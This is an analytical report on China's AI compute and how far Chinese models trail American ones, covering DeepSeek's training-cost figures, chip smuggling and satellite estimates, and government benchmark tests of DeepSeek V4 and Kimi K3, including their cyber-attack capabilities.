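An H800 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, so its chips ran at between 17 and 35 percent of their top speed, which is plausible. If the company had claimed only 500,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation would give over 90 percent, and no large training run comes near that.

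*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using general formulas for training cost, which predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but can't prove that they are true. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report.

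DeepSeek disclosed in its report that the total excludes earlier research and test runs, which are the main omission. The total also excludes the purchase of the chips, salaries, data and any failed attempts. SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million headline figure to taking one part from a bill of materials and calling it the price of the product. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. If that held for V3, the whole project would have needed at least 14 million GPU-hours, worth about $28 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

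### How many chips DeepSeek has

At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. It put the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million. The server figure is nearly 300 times the well-known $5.6 million, but the two are compatible. The $5.6 million is the rental value of 2,048 chips for two months, while the $1.6 billion is the price of all the servers, which the two companies also used for financial trading, experiments and serving customers.

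This estimate is hard to check. SemiAnalysis refers readers to a paid data product for the detail. The news site OODA Loop quoted the server figure as about $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis may have revised it after publication. The House committee on China later wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, but it took that figure from SemiAnalysis and included 10,000 older A100s.

In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), said it had not verified the posts but reported that Liang had paused further fundraising, partly out of frustration over them. 李 and 温 (2026), reporters for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, wrote in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that institutions investing in DeepSeek had confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the transcript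 was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions.

According to a summary by a Chinese technology site, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, apparently meaning Nvidia's H100 or a close relative. That looks like a flat contradiction of the 50,000 from SemiAnalysis, but much of the gap comes from the unit. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed by that of an H100. Of the 50,000 Hopper chips, about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. The committee's list makes the other 30,000 H20s, a slower chip that counts for only about 0.15 of an H100:

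10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents

The two figures are quite close, although Liang spoke 16 months later and a growing company should have had more chips by then. The comparison also depends on whether Liang's total includes Huawei chips. Cunningham reports that, according to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang equated with 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At roughly 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the Huawei chips alone would be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

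Liang had reasons to understate DeepSeek's chip stock, while SemiAnalysis and the House committee had reasons to overstate it. Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, a small stock made DeepSeek's results look more impressive, and admitting to any banned chips would have been unwise. SemiAnalysis sells research on chip supply and was arguing against the story that DeepSeek had done everything cheaply. The House committee wanted tighter export controls. Liang's and SemiAnalysis's figures are still within 25% of each other, which is mildly reassuring.

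Other remarks in the transcript are too loose to use as data. In the version 华尔街见闻 published as *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang says DeepSeek is 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months, then "simply" two years. His statement that chips are hard to get is more useful. He said the purchasing department would have done superbly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) during the year.

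### The hardware behind V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek previewed its next main model, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version (Pro) and a small one (Flash). The company said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. If DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips, American export controls would matter much less than the US government supposes.

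"Training" covers several jobs, however. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, needs by far the most arithmetic and requires chips to communicate constantly. Much of post-training is running the model to produce practice answers, which weaker chips can handle. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that Huawei chips did the pre-training. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of the year, months after V4 came out.

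The Shenzhen government made the matter less clear by claiming that a team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Huawei, not DeepSeek, led the team, which started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

The best evidence came from the released weights. A new model begins as a huge set of random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of that arrangement survive training. Will DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for a match, in work published as *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment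 Labs, November 2026).

V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores. V4-Pro and Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four chips belong to the Blackwell generation and need an American licence for export to China. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a match about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. For each model DePue linked to Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

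DePue acknowledges the method's limits. The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, but the claim that the same kind of chip did the training is an inference. The fingerprint also cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies are generally allowed to rent chips in other countries, and Tom's Hardware describes one that carried its training data to Malaysia on hard drives to use rented servers there.

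Unemployment Labs estimates from each model's size and training data that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. Its estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

Unlike DeepSeek with V3, Moonshot has not published how many tokens it used to train K3, so Cunningham assumes it used 35 trillion, the same as LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Cunningham's figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵). If Moonshot used 20 trillion or 50 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 or 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

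An incidental detail also helped narrow down which chips Meituan used to train LongCat. The company said it used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It didn't name them, but mentioned that each had less memory than an H800. As Cunningham points out, this rules out Huawei's newer Ascends. It suggests the older 910B or something similar. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat's weights, which supports Meituan's account.

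### Counting a whole country's chips

Estimates for China as a whole combine evidence of very different quality. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, whether bought, smuggled, made or rented. The results are as follows.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
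| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Indictments, press investigations |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Data centre projects, tender documents |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figures for legal imports are the most certain because Nvidia and its rival AMD are listed companies and must report their sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, also relies on financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. The figures for rented chips are the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

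A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much computing China's AI services need, and it also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. Assuming 10 percent would give a total of about 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give about 1.9 million.

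Customs records provide a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent of a world stock of 20 million.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the officials counted 16-bit operations, which would fit ChinaTalk's estimate quite well, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. Even a sincere declaration is hard to use until both sides agree on which operations to count.

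Estimates of Huawei's output differ too. US officials estimated that the company could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping export controls, treated 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. Analysts have to infer output from factory capacity, the share of chips that work and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, without which Huawei can't finish a chip. SemiAnalysis estimated from factory capacity alone that China could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if its most advanced production lines made nothing else. But Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit at present, so a count of the processors Huawei could produce will be higher than a count of finished products.

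The same analysts, however, nearly agree on how far Huawei trails American producers, which is what matters most to Washington. Even with its aggressive assumptions, the Council's essay puts Huawei at only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing output in 2026, and Epoch AI puts it at less than 4 percent. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production. Supporters of export controls have a reason to prefer low figures for Huawei, because they suggest that the controls work, but even a fourfold error in the number of chips would leave Huawei far behind.

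### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish sales records, so researchers have to rely on the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that, according to indictments and press reports, went missing outside China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted doubtful allegations, then allowed for undetected smuggling by assuming that the authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggled chips. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave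 a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, account for about nine-tenths of the missing chips. Some Supermicro employees are charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, and the indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million, a fifth of that total, reached China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. When news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is still quite fragile, since one court case moved it by 30 percent.

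Customs data also hint at chip smuggling through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this mismatch, because a smuggler has to deceive the Malaysian authorities but has less to fear in China, where selling these chips is legal. The mismatch isn't proof, since World Trade Atlas notes that customs codes can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and computers.

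The surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia is even more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that they reached $1.87 billion in a single month, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Malaysia may have been building its own data centres or re-exporting the computers.

Nvidia has said there is "no evidence of chip diversion", which is hard to reconcile with the indictments. The company loses sales if Washington tightens the rules, and campaigners for stricter enforcement have the opposite interest. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its figures on who owns the world's AI chips, so those figures understate China's share. C4ADS (2026), a research group, counted only the diverted chips it could trace through six months of government records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

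### Data centres from above

Satellite images can reveal the buildings that house large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared. The number and size of the cooling towers indicate how much heat the site must remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers use. Signs that a building is in use include water vapour, parked cars and blurred colours on the fans, which show that they are turning.

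Epoch AI infers from 170 megawatts of computing power that the data centre had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, twice as many as in May. That is 7 percent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The images do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from company disclosures and from which Huawei chips were available at the time. It uses a local government notice to date the opening of the next building. If Huawei had installed more efficient chips than Epoch AI assumes, the same cooling towers would support more computing capacity.

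This method works best for large new sites built for AI. A few thousand chips, enough to train a model like V4-Pro, would be much harder to spot in an ordinary data centre. Partly for this reason, Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the known Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. They leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because too little information is available.

### What only sites and records could settle

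Public sources establish the compute used in V3's final training run about as well as a formal declaration would. They also show that the United States has far more AI computing power than China. Even ChinaTalk's upper limit for China, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, is less than a quarter of the world's stock, so a government deciding whether it is ahead in chips would learn little more from an exact count.

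The same uncertainty would severely hinder a government that had to verify a limit on large training runs. Epoch AI's lower and upper estimates of chip smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 600 clusters of the size that trained V3. Public documents will not show whether such clusters exist, who uses them or what they are training.

But some of the missing records are outside China. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and Nvidia can inspect its customers' sites. ChinaTalk recommends making American cloud providers identify their customers, which US law could require without China's consent. That would narrow the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total, since rented chips make up over a third of the total.

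DeepSeek's purchase records, the logs of its failed and experimental runs, and the chips installed in Horinger are under Chinese control. Short of espionage, another government could see them only if China agreed to declarations or inspections. An inspector could check Liang's figure of 20,000 chips against invoices and serial numbers, whereas outsiders can only judge whether it is plausible.

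## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3: public benchmarks against government tests

DeepSeek's own test results put V4, which it previewed on 24 April 2026, about two months behind the best American models. A week later, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an estimate of about eight months, based on its own tests of V4. If CAISI was right, anyone who relied on DeepSeek's figures underestimated the gap by about six months, even though the model was free to download.

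### CAISI's test of V4

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger of the two versions, on nine benchmarks in five domains. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. For tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, it gave every model the same tools and token budget.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out: the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. The first is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, does not publish, though a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI built PortBench itself. In it, a model must rewrite a software tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

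The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4 came out. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model from March.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real programs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
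| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
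| **Overall score** | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which were the two held-out tests and the hacking puzzles. V4 attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated its results on the rest.

Chance can't explain the larger gaps. A later CAISI report gives PortBench scores of 43.8 percent for V4 (standard error 5.4) and 78.0 percent for GPT-5.5 (standard error 2.6). The difference is nearly six times its standard error. On GPQA-Diamond the difference is only about twice its standard error, so the two models could be almost equal there.

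CAISI also compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither clearly worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor clearly more expensive per token. On the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, V4's costs ranged from 53 percent lower than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent higher, and V4 was cheaper on five.

### How nine results became one score

CAISI took its scoring method from school testing. Item response theory treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

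*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The ratio of two models' odds on the same task therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities. This means the method assumes that a stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

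CAISI publishes abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points are worth a tenfold change in odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Take a task that V4 solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, and GPT-5.5 should solve the task 14 times in 15, or about 93 percent of the time. The margins of error on the two scores move this figure only between about 92 and 95 percent. For other tasks, the same factor gives:

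| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A fourteenfold difference in odds can be consistent with GPQA-Diamond scores of 90 and 96 percent, where the odds differ less than threefold, because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties. Both models nearly always solve the easiest tasks and nearly always fail the hardest, which pulls their percentages together.

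To turn points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that had V4's level of ability. This was GPT-5, from August 2025.

The single score leaves out how much V4's performance varies by subject. Under the formula, a model with a higher score should do better on every task, and Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4. Yet V4 scored higher than Opus on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Most of these leads could be chance, but V4 is clearly much closer to the American models in mathematics than in rewriting software or solving abstract puzzles. A government worried about cyberattacks should care more about the individual benchmark results in the table than about the overall score.

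The total also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Of the nine tests in the table, the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so those two and PortBench together make up half the total weight. V4 did worst on these three tests.

### Why DeepSeek's figures looked better

DeepSeek's scores appear to be genuine. CAISI repeated the GPQA-Diamond test to check that it was running V4 correctly, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. The two estimates differ because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different sets of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's report did not feature the three tests on which CAISI found the widest gaps.

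One explanation is that V4's training data included the public tests' questions, or that DeepSeek trained it on similar problems until its scores rose. V4's software engineering results fit this explanation, since it trailed Opus 4.6 by only 5 points on the public benchmark but by 16 on the held-out one.

But GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern as V4, with 73 percent on the public software test and 41 percent on PortBench, and that gap alone would not suggest that OpenAI had cheated. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than older tests do. Every model in the table scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for them to differ. So the held-out results show that DeepSeek's chosen tests overstated V4's ability, but they don't show that V4 was trained on the questions.

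A second Chinese company's model also did worse in CAISI's testing than the company had claimed. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between two of Anthropic's recent models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

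*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, is the widest comparison of public and private tests. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Overall, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models from mid-2024 onwards gave almost identical results. The authors suspect that developers of open models fail to filter benchmark questions out of their training data, or train with the tests in mind.

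The post also points out a bias in the opposite direction. Testers can keep their questions secret by running an open model privately, but to test a closed model they have to send the questions to its developer. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private benchmarks. Both could inflate closed models' scores and make open models seem further behind than they are.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

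Nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench, so DeepSeek can't check one of its most damaging results. CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of the benchmark, which would let others judge whether the tasks are sensible but not whether CAISI scored them correctly. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence for an outsider, because an independent foundation owns the questions and tests models on them itself.

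CAISI also has a national interest in finding Chinese models inferior. NIST, its parent standards institute, describes it as a key part of the effort to secure "American leadership in AI", and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well. It also published its settings and formula. Committing in advance rules out picking tests afterward, but an evaluator can still choose beforehand the kinds of test on which its own country's models tend to do well.

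CAISI has also changed its tests from one report to the next. When it assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added a benchmark of software attacks. It found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap from eight months to six between April and June, but dropping ARC-AGI-2 may also have reduced it.

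Statisticians have doubts about the method. CAISI's estimate for V4 applies item response theory to 35 models, whereas schools apply it to thousands of pupils. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the exams these tools were designed for, and that models' abilities may be skewed or bunched together.

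However, the formula is unlikely to explain why other groups find a smaller gap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that its index of AI capability also uses item response theory. Yet Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been only four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. The two groups differ mainly in the tests they use with the formula.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports part of CAISI's finding. UK AISI reported that V4 Pro matched a five-month-old Anthropic model on 70 short hacking tasks. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been a leader in hacking even when it was new. UK AISI works closely with CAISI and is hardly neutral between America and China,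 but it used different tests and had no part in choosing CAISI's. It said it had probably slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried hard to get the best performance from them.

Together, these results make the two-month gap that DeepSeek implied very hard to believe. They support a gap of between five and eight months for V4, depending on the skill, with CAISI's figure at the upper end.

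### Kimi K3 arrives

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company claimed that K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, perhaps the best model on sale to the public at the time, and substantially better than Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An independent ranking seemed to confirm it. Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, ranked K3 first for "front-end" coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*, was typical of the reaction. According to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. One of these was CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind.

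Investors also reacted to K3. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reported that shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7 percent on the Friday, although the company had just announced a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by 9 percent. Chip shares had already been falling before K3 came out, so K3 did not cause all of the decline. The largest fall Gordon mentions was almost 30 percent, for the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model was a month old.

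Some of the best-informed people in the industry had not expected such a model so soon. Gordon writes that many, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a Chinese laboratory would need another six months to approach the best American models. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. In O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (2026), however, the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead calls the alarmed response to the model an "overreaction" much like the one to DeepSeek in 2025.

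### The joint test

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. Moonshot had not yet posted the weights, and the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few cyber tests.

One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Models try to build the most powerful attack they can from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They earn credit for every stage they reach, from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target computer.

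| Result | K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average) | – |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The score for the best American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives figures from the institutes' chart.

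The zero is convincing even though 41 flaws is a small sample. A model able to take over the target 7 percent of the time would have only about one chance in twenty of failing on all 41, and the best American models succeeded about half the time. The exact scores depend on how the testers set up the benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, not 24, but a three-point difference matters little beside a 44-point gap.

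The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to over 40 percent.

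That one success may matter more to defenders than the average. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it at one and gave it initial access. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that had been built on purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

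Moonshot's general claims and the institutes' cyber results can both be true, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and still be poor at attacking a browser. But a reader who judged cyber ability from Moonshot's general claims would have thought China's best public model was nearly equal to America's in that area, when it was far behind.

### CAISI had tested Moonshot before

In November 2025, eight months before K3 came out, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model Moonshot had released on the 6th. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only "a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, K2 Thinking solved 56 percent of the tasks, against 55 percent for V3.1 and 63 percent for GPT-5. It also had only a tenth as many first-month downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek's R1.

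CAISI correctly drew the broader conclusion that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models close to the best in China. An official who read its evaluation in December 2025 would have known Moonshot's name and rank, but not what the company was building next, because CAISI had tested a finished product.

An analyst could also have extrapolated from Moonshot's earlier models. On Epoch AI's index, K2 Thinking scored 145.6, K2.5 (January 2026) scored 148.2 and K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6. Extending that trend to mid-July gives about 155, between the scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, American models that were then seven and five months old.

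Chris McGuire, a technology analyst interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), read the joint test as placing K3 about six months behind in cyber skills, and he put China six to eight months behind overall. By that measure, K3 arrived roughly when expected, and people who declared America's lead over had relied too much on Moonshot's own scores and a coding ranking. Other measures put K3 closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On this evidence, Chinese progress had accelerated, but K3 had not caught up with the leading American models.

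The surprise of July 2026 therefore had a different cause from that of January 2025. Nobody in the US government had the job of testing DeepSeek's models and making the results known before R1 was released. CAISI was doing that job by the time K3 came out, but its reports covered only models that were already public, and policymakers assumed that April's eight-month gap would still hold in July.

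### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap range from about three to ten months. Some of this disagreement is real uncertainty, but much of it arises because the groups measured different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five domains | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
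| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open model and the best closed ones | about 3 months |

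The groups also disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or growing. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap across all subjects had been growing since R1 came out.

The word "behind" is also ambiguous. New models appear every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can count from the nearest American model that scores higher, count from the nearest that scores lower, or measure the distance between trend lines fitted to each country's models. The first method understates the gap and the second overstates it.

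Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). When it came out in April 2026, it was either five months behind or more than eight, depending on which of the two it is compared with. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 is also wide, running from 148.4, below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, above the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

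Percentages are an even worse measure of the gap because they depend on where the scale starts. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that only 2.7 percent separates the top American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about 5 percent of GPT-5.5's score and corresponds to four months. On CAISI's scale, V4's score is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's. A planner can't learn from either percentage what the weaker model is unable to do.

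Estimates also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after new releases from four American companies. The lag grows by one day each day until a better model replaces the old one, so Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

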